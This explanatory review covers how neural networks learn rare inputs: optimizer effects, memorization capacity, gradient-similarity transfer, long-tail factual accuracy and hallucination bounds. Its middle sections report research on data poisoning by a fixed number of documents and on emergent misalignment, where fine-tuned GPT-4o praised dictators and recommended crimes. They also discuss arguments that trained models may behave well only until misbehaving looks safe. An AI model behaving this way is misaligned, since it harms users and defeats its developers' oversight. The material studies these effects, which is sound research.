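With a step size of a = 1, the error on a class with a frequency of 0.1 halves in about 7 steps, while the error on a class with a frequency of one in a million takes about 693,000 steps to halve. Raising the step size helps only a little, because training becomes unstable when the step size exceeds 1/p₁, where p₁ is the frequency of the most common class. If p₁ is 0.1, the largest safe step size is 10, and the error on the rare class still takes about 69,000 steps to halve.

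Sign descent, a simplified form of Adam, uses only the sign of each gradient and moves every parameter by the same amount. The frequency pₖ changes the size of the gradient but not its sign, so it doesn't affect the step. If both parameters start at 1 and the step size is 0.01, the error on both classes halves in 50 steps. However, a fixed step never settles exactly on the best value and can keep overshooting it.

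Kunstner and colleagues prove a similar result for a simple classifier in which all inputs of a class are identical. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the loss on class k after time t is proportional to 1/(pₖt). Under sign descent, it falls exponentially at a rate that doesn't depend on the class's frequency. A better optimizer can therefore remove the delay. But in both problems, learning one class never interferes with learning another, so the results don't show what happens when common and rare inputs compete for the same parameters.

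The small language model that learned rare words with Adam but not with gradient descent was a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, that Kunstner and colleagues trained on Wikipedia text. They divided the tokens to be predicted into ten groups with roughly equal numbers of tokens, from the most common words to the rarest. After 15,000 steps of gradient descent, the loss on the rarest group was still higher than at the start of training. Adam also did better on text the model hadn't trained on, so its advantage didn't come only from fitting the rare words in the training data.

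The researchers then looked for the same effect outside language. They took about 50,000 images from MNIST, which has ten classes, and added about 51,000 copies with a small barcode in one corner. The barcodes divided the copies into 10,240 new classes of five images each. Gradient descent learned the ten original classes but made almost no progress on the barcoded images, while Adam made progress on both. When the researchers trained on the barcoded images alone, gradient descent also reached negligible error within 200 steps, so the difficulty came from the imbalance, not the barcodes. They found a similar gap on a subset of ImageNet with Zipf-like class sizes.

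Even a linear model trained on random inputs, with labels unrelated to them, reproduced the gap. But imbalance didn't always cause it. When the inputs were nearly orthogonal (pointing in unrelated directions), gradient descent learned rare classes quickly too. It also fitted every class in the linear model if training ran long enough, so Kunstner and colleagues describe the gap mainly as a difference in speed early in training. That early period can be long in a large model.

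The advantage of sign-based methods depends on how quickly word frequencies fall with rank. *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (2025) analyzes a simple model that predicts each word from the one before it. As the vocabulary grows, sign descent with a well-chosen step size needs fewer steps than gradient descent if the frequency of the kth most common word falls as 1/k or more slowly, but it scales worse if the frequency falls faster.

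A newer optimizer, Muon, may reduce the effect of frequency further. Adam rescales each parameter separately, while Muon splits the gradient of a whole parameter matrix into independent directions and gives them all the same strength. If common facts produce strong directions and rare facts produce weak ones, the rare facts then affect the update as much as the common ones.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, trained a language model with 160 million parameters to answer questions about more than 200,000 people with invented biographies, whose frequencies in the training data followed a power law. The model reached nearly perfect accuracy on the people who appeared most often, whether the optimizer was Muon, Adam or gradient descent with momentum. On the rarest people, it did poorly with gradient descent, and it learned substantially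 faster and more evenly with Muon than with Adam. Most of this gain remained when the researchers used Muon only for the parts of the network thought to store facts, and Adam for the rest.

They also proved, for a one-layer model, that Muon learns rare and common facts at nearly the same rate. With Adam, the rates could be nearly as even or much less even, depending on how the model represented the facts. The proof assumes that the representations of different facts are orthogonal, which was approximately true of the 3,000 facts they checked in an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. The biography experiment was small and artificial, and its questions mainly tested recall of stored facts.

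### A false cue learned from a few images

Rare examples can also teach a network something wrong. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) took three standard datasets of 50,000 or 60,000 images and added a fixed visual pattern, such as a small square or a patch of random noise, to a few training images from one class. The pattern was unrelated to the class but appeared with no other. After training, they added it to test images and counted how often this raised the predicted probability of that class by more than 10 percentage points.

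With the strongest noise pattern, this happened significantly more often after only one to three marked training images. The result held in all six combinations of dataset and class that they report in the main text. Patterns spread across the whole image were generally easier to learn than small ones. Accuracy on ordinary test images barely changed, so an average score would not have revealed the problem. The pattern itself somewhat reduced accuracy on images that contained it, even without any marked training images, and accuracy on those images dropped further with 10 to 100 marked training images.

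Yang and colleagues also tested natural cues, using photographs of objects in settings such as autumn, dim light and grass. They removed every training image with one setting, then put back a few that all showed the same kind of object. In five of nine trials, ten such images made the network significantly more likely to mistake other objects in that setting for that kind of object. The network in these trials had already trained on ImageNet, and all the experiments were on image classification.

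A likely reason for the strong effect is that no common example contradicted the cue. In the trick-question example, the common answer conflicted with the rare one, but in these experiments the common images never contained the pattern, so they gave the network no reason to ignore it. Weight decay, a penalty on large parameter values, weakened the false association but didn't remove it completely. The marked images had correct labels, so the network could fit every one of them and still do badly on new images with the same mark. Fitting a rare training example therefore doesn't guarantee good behavior on similar inputs.

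### Whether the count or the share matters

Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found in 2025 that whether language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters learned an unusual behavior depended on the number of relevant documents rather than their share of the training data. If this holds more widely, a larger corpus doesn't weaken the effect of a fixed number of rare documents.

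Experiments on verbatim memory gave a different result. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) trained language models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. It inserted book passages, invented biographies and test questions into the training data from one to 256 times each. The inserted text made up at most 0.08% of the tokens. Models memorized a text better when it made up a larger share of the corpus. For example, a password that appeared once was easier to recover from models trained on the smaller corpus.

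The two studies' results may differ because one measured learning a single behavior from many documents and the other measured storing many separate texts. Forgetting is another possible explanation. Wei and colleagues also inserted the texts at different stages of training and found that a model could forget a text if it stopped appearing. A larger corpus contains more training on other material after a rare text last appears, and so more opportunity to overwrite it. Huang and colleagues saw something similar in narrow networks, where common tasks erased what the network had learned from rare ones.

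### How much language models can memorize

Feldman's theory suggests that an accurate model should memorize nearly every example that is the only one of its kind. Whether a language model can do this depends on its capacity, which Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured in bits in *How much do language models memorize?* They trained models on random strings, which have no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them only by storing them. The total amount stored leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, or 704 bits, so a model with a million parameters could store about 5,000 such strings.

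Other estimates differ, partly because the methods differ. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites estimates from 2 to about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only about 0.8 for its own networks when they had to memorize random labels.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could store about 29 billion bits, or 41 million random strings of this kind. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model of that size trained on 15 trillion tokens, which leaves an average of about 0.002 bits of capacity per token. Ordinary text is much more predictable than random strings, but such a model still clearly can't store every passage that appears once.

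Experiments with real text fit this picture. Morris and colleagues trained models on web text with all duplicates removed. Given the beginning of each passage, models trained on small sets could reproduce almost all of their training data. As the training set grew beyond the model's capacity, the model stored less about individual passages and began to learn more general patterns. With the largest training sets, it completed passages from its training data no more often than passages it had never seen. But this test only counts exact completions, and in some cases Morris and colleagues could identify training passages from the loss with high accuracy even though the model couldn't reproduce any of them.

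Verbatim memorization of books also seems to depend on repetition. Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization*, reconstructed *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* almost exactly from a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, starting from only the first 500 tokens. They could extract more text from popular books, which probably have more copies in the training data. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) found that memorization varied widely between books and between models, and that the largest models memorized some books heavily while smaller ones memorized much less of them.

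These results make it unlikely that pretraining memorizes most passages that occur once. Fine-tuning could be different, because its datasets are much smaller. The Olmo 3 team reused instruction data with 1.45 million examples, and an 8-billion-parameter model has a theoretical capacity of about 20,000 bits for each one. That is an upper limit, because pretraining will already have used much of the capacity.

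### From rare words to rare situations

Kunstner and colleagues studied rare next tokens, which are a special case because a language model's final layer has separate parameters for each token. When Adam rescales the updates to a rare token's parameters, it speeds up learning of that token. But a rare situation may involve only common words, in both the input and the reply. If the model handles it with parameters that common inputs also use, those inputs will largely determine how Adam scales the updates, and Adam may do little to speed up learning of the rare situation.

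Kunstner and colleagues suggest that Adam could also help with rare sentences or rules if the middle layers of the network represent them separately, but they didn't test this. The Muon experiment didn't test it either, although the rare people in it were closer to rare subjects than to rare words. A model can learn a rare person's birthday by storing one more fact, but to respond well to an unfamiliar emergency, it may have to recognize what kind of situation it is in and choose between several familiar responses. None of these optimizer experiments measured that.

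## The case that behavior on rare inputs follows from common ones

A model that has stored nothing about a rare input still produces an output for it, using parameters shaped mostly by common inputs. Some researchers conclude that behavior on a rare input depends mainly on which common inputs the network handles similarly, and that the rare input's own weight in the loss matters little. Whether this should reassure a developer depends on which behavior carries over from the common inputs.

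### How a training step on one input affects another

Every training example adjusts parameters that other inputs also use. If the software takes a small step of size η to lower the loss on an input x, the loss on another input x′ becomes approximately

L(x′, new θ) ≈ L(x′, θ) − η ∇L(x′) · ∇L(x)

The dot is the inner product, which multiplies the two gradients parameter by parameter and adds up the results. To this approximation, the step on x lowers the loss on x′ if the inner product is positive, raises it if the inner product is negative, and leaves it unchanged if the inner product is zero. In the trick-question example, common and rare questions pulled the shared parameter t in opposite directions. Only trick questions used the parameter f, so training on common questions could not change it.

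*Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective* (Charpiat, Girard and colleagues, 2021) uses the inner product of two inputs' output gradients to define how similar the inputs are for a given network. In a simple network, the inner product is large when the inputs activate the same internal units and those units affect both outputs in the same direction. Two inputs that look unrelated to a person can therefore be similar for the network. *On the Interpretability of Regularisation for Neural Networks Through Model Gradient Similarity* (2022) uses the same quantity and links greater similarity between gradients to better generalization.

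Adding up the effects of all the kinds of input shows how much a rare kind r depends on its own weight. One step on the expected loss changes the loss on kind r by about

ΔLᵣ ≈ −η [pᵣ ∇Lᵣ · ∇Lᵣ + Σ pₖ ∇Lₖ · ∇Lᵣ]

where the sum runs over every other kind k. Suppose that kind r makes up one in a million examples, that the combined gradient of the other kinds is as long as its own, and that the cosine between the two is 0.01, which means they are almost at right angles. The other kinds then change the loss on kind r 10,000 times as much as its own examples do.

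Early in training, then, even a slight overlap with common inputs can outweigh the rare examples' contribution. The rare examples gain relative influence as the common gradients shrink. If training converges to a point where the average gradient is zero, the two terms in the brackets cancel. Any error on the rare kind that more training on it could still correct then persists because the gradients from the other kinds oppose the correction, as the common questions kept t near 1.

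The formula describes one small step. It isn't enough by itself to predict the result of a long training run, because the gradients change as the parameters move and Adam rescales them.

Charpiat and colleagues describe a case where the labels of similar inputs outweighed an input's own label. They trained a network to line up satellite photographs with maps of buildings, using maps that were badly aligned. They then corrected the maps with the network's predictions and trained again, for three rounds. The median error fell from 18 pixels in the original maps to 3.5, and it fell about as far when they added more noise to the maps at the start. They attribute this to the network effectively averaging the labels of inputs it treats as similar, so that errors in individual labels cancel. A network that had memorized its training labels would have reproduced each map's error.

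### A rare phrase learned from more common relatives

English speakers sometimes say "a beautiful five days" instead of "five beautiful days", which is odd because "a" normally goes with a singular noun. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, tested whether language models learn this construction from its own examples or from more common related phrases.

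They used a corpus of about 100 million tokens, small enough to search thoroughly, and found 2,448 sentences with the construction, about 0.02% of the total. They trained small language models from scratch on the full corpus and on a version that replaced those sentences with other text to keep the length the same. They then tested the models on 2,027 new examples that human raters had found clearly acceptable. A model passed an example only if it preferred the correct phrase to all four damaged versions of it, such as one with the adjective and number swapped. Random guessing would pass 6.25% of the time.

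Models trained on the full corpus passed about 70% of the examples, and models trained without the 2,448 sentences detected as containing the construction passed 47%. The second group therefore kept nearly two thirds of the improvement over chance. These models also kept some of the finer restrictions on the construction and, like the human raters, disfavored phrases such as "a blue five pencils".

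Misra and Mahowald also replaced the 2,448 phrases with a scrambled version that breaks English word order, like "five beautiful a days", and tested whether models learned the scrambled pattern. The models passed only 37% of those tests. They had more trouble learning this pattern from thousands of examples than learning the original pattern from related phrases and no examples. This comparison may overstate how much related phrases help, because ordinary English probably worked against the scrambled pattern as well as failing to support it.

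Misra and Mahowald then removed possible relatives of the construction from the corpus, along with the construction itself. Sentences that treat a quantity as a single thing, as in "a few days" or "six months is a long time", were about 25 times as common as the construction, and removing them made it about 36.5% less likely on average. Removing random text had much less effect. Removing phrases like "the beautiful five days", which look like the closest relatives, made almost no difference. Part of the transfer came from a fairly shallow regularity. Adjectives follow "a" about 15 times as often as numbers do, and the construction became less likely when the researchers evened out the two frequencies.

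Removing related examples mattered much less when the construction's own sentences stayed in the corpus, so direct and related examples can partly substitute for one another. Models also generally learned more from 1,224 of the construction's sentences when the wording was varied than when it was repetitive. Misra and Mahowald present the study as proof that transfer from related examples can happen, but they tested only the form of one construction in one language and did not test its meaning.

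### Narrow training with broad effects

Transfer can also spread unwanted behavior. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of the model's answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, as were 6% of its answers to a wider set of 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues instead fine-tuned on the same kind of vulnerable code presented as material for a security course.

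The fine-tuning data contained none of the questions on which behavior changed, so those questions contributed nothing to the expected loss at that stage. Earlier post-training had taught the model to answer such questions harmlessly, but fine-tuning on other inputs still changed its answers. The control also shows that the model learned more than to write bad code, since very similar code had different effects depending on the intention the request implied.

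Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) extended the result to eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They generated 6,000 questions in each area and paired them with correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers in any area made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning on correct answers did not. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones. A version of GPT-4o without safety training became misaligned to a similar degree, so the cause can't simply be that fine-tuning erased the safety training.

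Wang and colleagues also produced broad misalignment through reinforcement learning, by rewarding a reasoning model for inaccurate answers. A reward is a single number and contains far less information than a written answer, so they infer that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it internally.

The share of bad data still mattered. In datasets of 6,000 examples, mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were wrong, but with code it did not appear until 75% was insecure. An internal feature linked to misalignment became more active when as little as 5% of the data was bad, although the misalignment score was still zero.

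Later studies reproduced the effect in open models, though its size depends on how researchers measure it. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misaligned answers at rates of 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% after fine-tuning on bad medical, financial and sports advice, measured on 168 prompts outside those subjects. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and tested eight kinds of bad behavior with 3,202 prompts, excluding any that overlapped with the fine-tuning subject. Models fine-tuned on good answers to the same questions showed almost no increase in bad behavior. Models with similar overall rates often misbehaved in very different ways, so a single rate is a poor guide to which inputs the fine-tuning has affected. The team trained each combination with only one random seed.

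Other results are less stable. In Nadaf's experiments with an open model of 14 billion parameters, training on insecure code led to misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time. Framing the same code as educational, which was the original control, led to 4.5% to 8.0%, so it did not clearly reduce misalignment. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained the same model alternately on bad and good financial advice. At first, about 40 good examples seemed to undo the misalignment and keep it from returning. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and once the lengths were similar, the model became misaligned again when training returned to bad advice. The OpenAI team's finding that 120 examples of secure code almost completely reversed the effect in GPT-4o should therefore be treated with caution, although Rao and colleagues didn't test that model.

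### Predicting which inputs will change

Wang and colleagues explain emergent misalignment through characters that the model learned to imitate in pretraining. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into many features, to find what fine-tuning had changed. One feature was most active on speech by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed them. On this account, fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens such a character because the character makes that advice more likely, and the model then takes on the character's other habits too.

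In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of similar features in four open models by searching a million documents from an open pretraining corpus. They retrieved stories about villains, domination and harmful agents. If they are right, a fine-tuned model's answer to a rare question can depend on fiction in its pretraining data that is unrelated to the question.

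Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers to prompts that were closer to the fine-tuning prompts. They measured closeness before fine-tuning, by comparing the model's internal representation of each test prompt with the average representation of the fine-tuning prompts. Over 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 for models that had not been fine-tuned. Harm showed no such relationship with distance when they instructed a model to play an evil character. They reject the idea that fine-tuning causes a wholesale change of character.

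Rewriting the same content in a different format, such as turning advice into code, reduced misalignment by about half on average. These results fit the view that influence spreads by similarity. However, the correlation of −0.73 comes from whichever layer of each network gave the best result, and the automatic judge agreed only moderately with human ratings.

Nadaf tested the inner-product formula more directly, using the first step that Adam would take from the original model. For 75 groups of unrelated questions, he computed how far that step would move the model toward misaligned answers. Insecure code had a stronger effect than the same code framed as educational in 69% of the groups, but the difference was only about 7% of the effect they shared. The measurement also predicted which questions would move most over the next 375 steps, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80.

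The formula did much worse at identifying harmful training data. A training step on ordinary, harmless conversations pointed slightly more toward misaligned answers, measured by cosine, than a step on insecure code did. The formula therefore seems to help predict which inputs will see a change in behavior, but helps much less in predicting whether the change will be harmful. Nadaf worked alone and with a single model, so the result needs replication. Domingues and colleagues reviewed the competing explanations and consider it an open question why narrow fine-tuning has such broad effects.

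### When the data leave the choice open

Models can fit the same data equally well and still behave differently on other inputs. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave this problem its usual name, underspecification, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Models that score equally on held-out data (examples from the training distribution set aside for testing) can perform differently on stress tests that probe particular weaknesses.

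Such differences can easily go unnoticed on rare inputs, since an average score barely reflects whether a model has learned them. Which of these models a developer gets then depends largely on inductive bias, meaning whatever makes training more likely to produce one solution than others that fit the data equally well.

Emergent misalignment is a more recent test of how much freedom the data leave. A model could fit a set of bad financial advice by learning to give such advice and changing nothing else. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for an outcome closer to this by fine-tuning an open 32-billion-parameter model on bad financial advice with several step-size schedules. They found no run that had equal or lower training loss than another and was clearly better aligned on unrelated questions. They also cite Soligo and colleagues, who found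 that training reaches a generally misaligned solution more easily than a narrow one.

The bias pushed different runs toward the same harmful outcome. If the choice were arbitrary, the runs should have ended in noticeably different places. Zhang and colleagues varied only the schedule, on one model and one dataset, so a stronger intervention might still reach the narrow solution.

### Whether networks generalize as intended

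Disagreement about inductive bias is now central to a wider dispute about whether trained systems will have the goals their developers want. A common pessimistic argument relies on counting. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives its general form: if there are many more possible outcomes of type X than of type Y, X is much more likely unless there is a strong reason to expect Y. Applied to AI, the argument is that many possible goals would lead to good performance in training, but only a few of them are the intended ones.

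In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) dispute the claim that training will probably produce systems that behave well only until an opportunity to misbehave looks real. They object that the counting argument for this claim would also predict that neural networks never generalize. Their example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so astronomically many functions fit the 992 examples, and nearly all of them give wrong answers on nearly every other pair. Yet trained networks learn to add, and larger networks, which can represent more of the wrong functions, usually generalize better.

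Networks can fit their training data and still generalize badly. Belrose and Pope cite experiments by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who trained networks with an extra reward for failing on a separate set of examples. These networks had nearly perfect training accuracy but did no better than chance on new data, and their parameters were often close to those of networks that generalized well. In one example, ordinary training reached 98.5% on new data, while the nearby bad networks scored below 53% on a task where guessing gets 50%. Training loss did not distinguish the good networks from the bad ones, yet ordinary training found a good one. Belrose and Pope conclude that deep learning has a strong bias toward generalizing as people want, because otherwise it would not be commercially useful.

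The commercial argument is weakest for rare inputs. A product can succeed if it works on the requests customers usually send, so its success is weak evidence of how it handles a one-in-ten-million request. Belrose and Pope also cite work by John Miller and colleagues, who found that performance on the training distribution strongly predicts performance on fairly different test sets. But that finding also concerns average scores.

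Several replies to the essay accept that networks generalize but dispute what follows from that. Simple functions correspond to more settings of a network's parameters than complicated ones do. A counting argument that weights functions accordingly correctly predicts that networks will learn addition, because addition is a simple rule. But the simplest behavior that fits the training data may not be the one the developer intended. On this view, optimists and pessimists agree that inductive bias determines which solution a network learns, but disagree about how often that solution is the intended one.

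One commenter answers that such pessimism would also rule out image classifiers and speech synthesis, and points out that assistants can follow instructions in other languages even when the instruction data are in English. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares predict that current training methods will produce AI systems with preferences very different from human ones. *Unfalsifiable Stories of Doom*, a reply to them, objects that they offer no theory that data could test.

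Emergent misalignment counts against the strongest optimistic position, because OpenAI's researchers and others found a consistent bias toward behavior that surprised them. It doesn't support the simple counting argument either, since the outcome was far from random. Li and colleagues could predict from the original model which prompts would be affected most, but only after other researchers had discovered the harm. Zhang and colleagues found that the model's internal activity before fine-tuning explained only about 20% to 50% of the variation in how harmless its answers were afterward. Neither method lets a developer determine in advance what a network will do when the data leave the choice open.

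A reply to Belrose and Pope describes an experiment in which a small number of examples corrected an agent's behavior. Langosco and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to go right, and kept doing so when the coin was elsewhere. Placing the coin at random in a couple of percent of the training episodes was enough to make the agent seek the coin. The common episodes were compatible with both behaviors, so training on them did not counteract the correction from the rare ones. The researchers could fix the problem with so few examples because they already knew which detail the training levels had left ambiguous.

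## Does frequency still predict what language models get right?

If training barely constrains a model on rare inputs, its accuracy should fall as the subject of a question becomes rarer in the training data, and larger models should improve only slowly on the rarest subjects. Factual questions are the easiest way to check this, because each has a definite answer and researchers can count the supporting documents in an open corpus. Tasks that require a skill, such as decoding a cipher, show a rather different pattern.

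### Counting the documents behind a fact

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) compared models' accuracy on questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions with the number of relevant documents in the models' pretraining data. For a question about where Dante was born, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. To find them, they ran software that identifies people, places and things over 2.1 terabytes of text, including the pretraining data for two families of open models, BLOOM (560 million to 176 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (125 million to 20 billion).

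Accuracy rose steeply with the number of relevant documents. On TriviaQA, the largest BLOOM model answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. This is probably not because questions about rare facts are harder, since people who could read the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. The counts are rough. In a manual check of 300 matched documents, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. Such errors are more likely to weaken the measured relationship than to create it.

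To test whether the documents caused the accuracy, Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, a filtered collection of English web pages. They then took 100 questions from each band of document counts (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on), deleted every document relevant to those questions, and retrained the model on the remaining 70% or so of the corpus. Accuracy fell a good deal on questions that originally had many relevant documents, which shows that accuracy on common facts depends on the documents that contain them. It hardly changed on questions that originally had few, because the first model already did badly on them, so the experiment can't show much about rare facts.

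Accuracy on rare questions improved slowly with model size. Among questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, it rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of parameters grew by a given factor. By extending that trend, Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a BLOOM model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters, over five million times as many as the largest BLOOM model has, to match people or a strong specialized system. Their introduction instead gives 10¹⁵, which is still more than five thousand times as many. Neither number is a useful forecast, because both come from extending the trend far beyond the data and assuming that nothing changes except size.

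Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, used a measure of how common a fact is that is easier to compute: how often people view the Wikipedia page of the question's subject. They built PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions of 16 types, such as who directed a film or what someone's occupation is. The best of the ten models they tested, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, answered 35% of the questions correctly. Nearly all the benefit of size came from the more popular questions. On the 4,000 least popular, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 15%, one with 20 billion scored 16%, and GPT-3 scored 19%.

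Popularity made little difference on questions about which country something belongs to, where accuracy was high at every level of popularity. A model can often infer the country from the name without having stored the answer. Popularity mattered much more for questions about occupations, authors and directors, which a model can seldom infer from a name.

The two studies measured different parts of the long tail, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether scale helps with it. Most TriviaQA questions are about facts that appear between 100 and 100,000 times in the pretraining data, and Mallen and colleagues suspected that earlier studies had found large benefits from scale because the questions in those studies concerned popular subjects. A larger model may learn moderately rare facts and still miss the rarest. *Head-to-Tail* (2023) found that GPT-4's accuracy also declined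 from popular to obscure subjects, but even for the most popular group it correctly answered only 48% of general questions.

### Rare facts in 2026

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, tested much newer models on facts about which sources disagree. They chose web pages that a standard quality filter would discard, since developers are less likely to give such text extra weight, and searched them for conflicting statements. For example, one site gives Mother Teresa's birth date as August 26, 1910, and another gives August 27. The researchers kept a question only if independent sources supported both versions, which left 1,094 questions.

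They tested 32 models on the questions without access to search. An answer was complete if it gave every verified version and nothing wrong, partial if it gave only some, and failed if it gave none or included an error. The best model, Kimi K3, gave complete answers to 52.4% of the questions, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 at about 50%. All three failed on only 2% to 3%. Newer models have come out since the study, so the best performance may now be higher.

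The Qwen3.5 models show how much size matters within a single family.

| Parameters | Complete | Partial | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 1.7% | 17.0% | 81.4% |
| 9 billion | 12.3% | 46.3% | 41.5% |
| 27 billion | 19.5% | 55.5% | 25.1% |
| 122 billion | 28.2% | 57.2% | 14.5% |
| 397 billion | 32.3% | 59.2% | 8.5% |

The failure rate roughly halved with each fivefold increase in size. Size helped much more here than Mallen and colleagues found on their least popular questions, but the two tests aren't directly comparable. Mother Teresa is well known, and requiring independent sources would have excluded facts that only one or two pages mention. A model also failed only if it missed both versions of a fact.

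Frequency still helped predict the results. Pan and colleagues counted the documents that supported each version of a fact. When the count for the more common version was one standard deviation higher, the failure rate was about 10 percentage points lower. When the count for the less common version was one standard deviation higher, the share of complete answers was about 15 points higher. That share also varied by subject, averaging 38.7% across the models for people, organizations and events but only 6.2% for consumer products and services.

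Some of the missing facts were probably in the models' parameters. When GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned before answering, its share of complete answers rose by 14 percentage points, although it had no new information. Badhe and colleagues point out another way a model can fail to produce a fact it has stored. Software commonly discards the least probable tokens at each step to keep text coherent, and the correct answer to an obscure question may be among them. A wrong answer is therefore only indirect evidence of what a model learned in training.

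One weakness of the 2026 benchmark is that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the questions, graded the answers and was one of the models tested. It finished behind four others, so any advantage this gave it was not enough to put it first.

### A floor under errors on arbitrary facts

Some errors would remain even if a model stored everything in its training data. Kalai and colleagues prove this for arbitrary facts, meaning facts that follow no pattern, so that no amount of information about other people would help a model work out a particular person's birthday. They define the singleton rate, s, as the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the total number of training examples, N. With a probability of at least 99%, the error rate of a base model (a model after pretraining but before post-training) then satisfies

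error ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. The model gives some group of answers a probability above 1/m, and δ is the absolute difference between that group's share of the model's outputs and its share of the training examples. Training on the cross-entropy loss tends to make δ small, because whenever the two shares differ, raising or lowering the probabilities of the whole group would reduce the loss.

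Suppose the training data contain 100 million statements about birthdays. Twenty million people appear once each, and five million people appear 16 times each. The singleton rate is 20 million out of 100 million, or 20%, even though 80% of the people appear only once. The term 2/m subtracts about half a percentage point, and the term in N subtracts about 1.5 points. A perfectly calibrated base model will therefore give a wrong birthday at least about 18% of the time. With only a million statements in the same proportions, the term in N would be about 12 points and the minimum error rate would drop below 8%, so the theorem is informative only for large sets of facts.

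These errors come from questions about people absent from the training data, so a model could store all 25 million birthdays perfectly and still be subject to the bound. By Turing's estimate, a singleton rate of 20% means that about 20% of new birthday questions will concern such people, and a guess at a birthday is right only about once in 365 tries. The bound is therefore compatible with Feldman's theory that accurate models memorize single examples. Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated algorithm can keep its error rate to at most about 20% in this example, so the bound is close to the lowest error rate any calibrated model can achieve.

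The theorem assumes that the training data contain no errors, that each fact can be written in only one way, that the questions in use are as varied as those in training, and that the answers are independent. A model can do better than the bound suggests when a name hints at a person's country. Kalai and colleagues expect errors in the data and multiple ways to state a fact to raise real error rates. An earlier version of the bound, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), left out questions and expressions of uncertainty. *Innovation* (2026) notes that this earlier bound gives no useful limit once the corpus is large enough relative to the number of possible facts missing from it, unless one adds an assumption about how probabilities are spread over facts.

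A model can avoid all errors by always answering "I don't know", but it is then badly calibrated, because its outputs look nothing like its training data. In the birthday example, δ would have to be at least 0.18 for the floor to disappear. The floor would also be lower if the training data contained many statements of uncertainty, because each one adds to N without adding to the singletons. Kalai and colleagues therefore say that such errors are inevitable only for base models.

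Post-training can teach a model to abstain, but common tests discourage it. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine give no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a guess at an unknown birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, and abstaining earns nothing. They propose that tests state how confident a model should be before answering and set the penalty for errors to match. If the required confidence is 90%, a correct answer earns one point and an error loses nine, so the same guess would lose almost nine points on average. This penalty discourages guessing but gives the model no more information about the birthday.

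### Skills and the pull of probable text

Frequency should matter less when the answer follows from the input, since a model could decode a message it has never seen by applying the cipher's rule, but it still has an effect. *Embers of Autoregression* tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, most of which had a single correct answer regardless of frequency. One was decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along in the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the answer was a probable sentence, but 13% when it was an improbable string of words. When reversing a list of words, its accuracy was 97% for probable answers and 53% for improbable ones.

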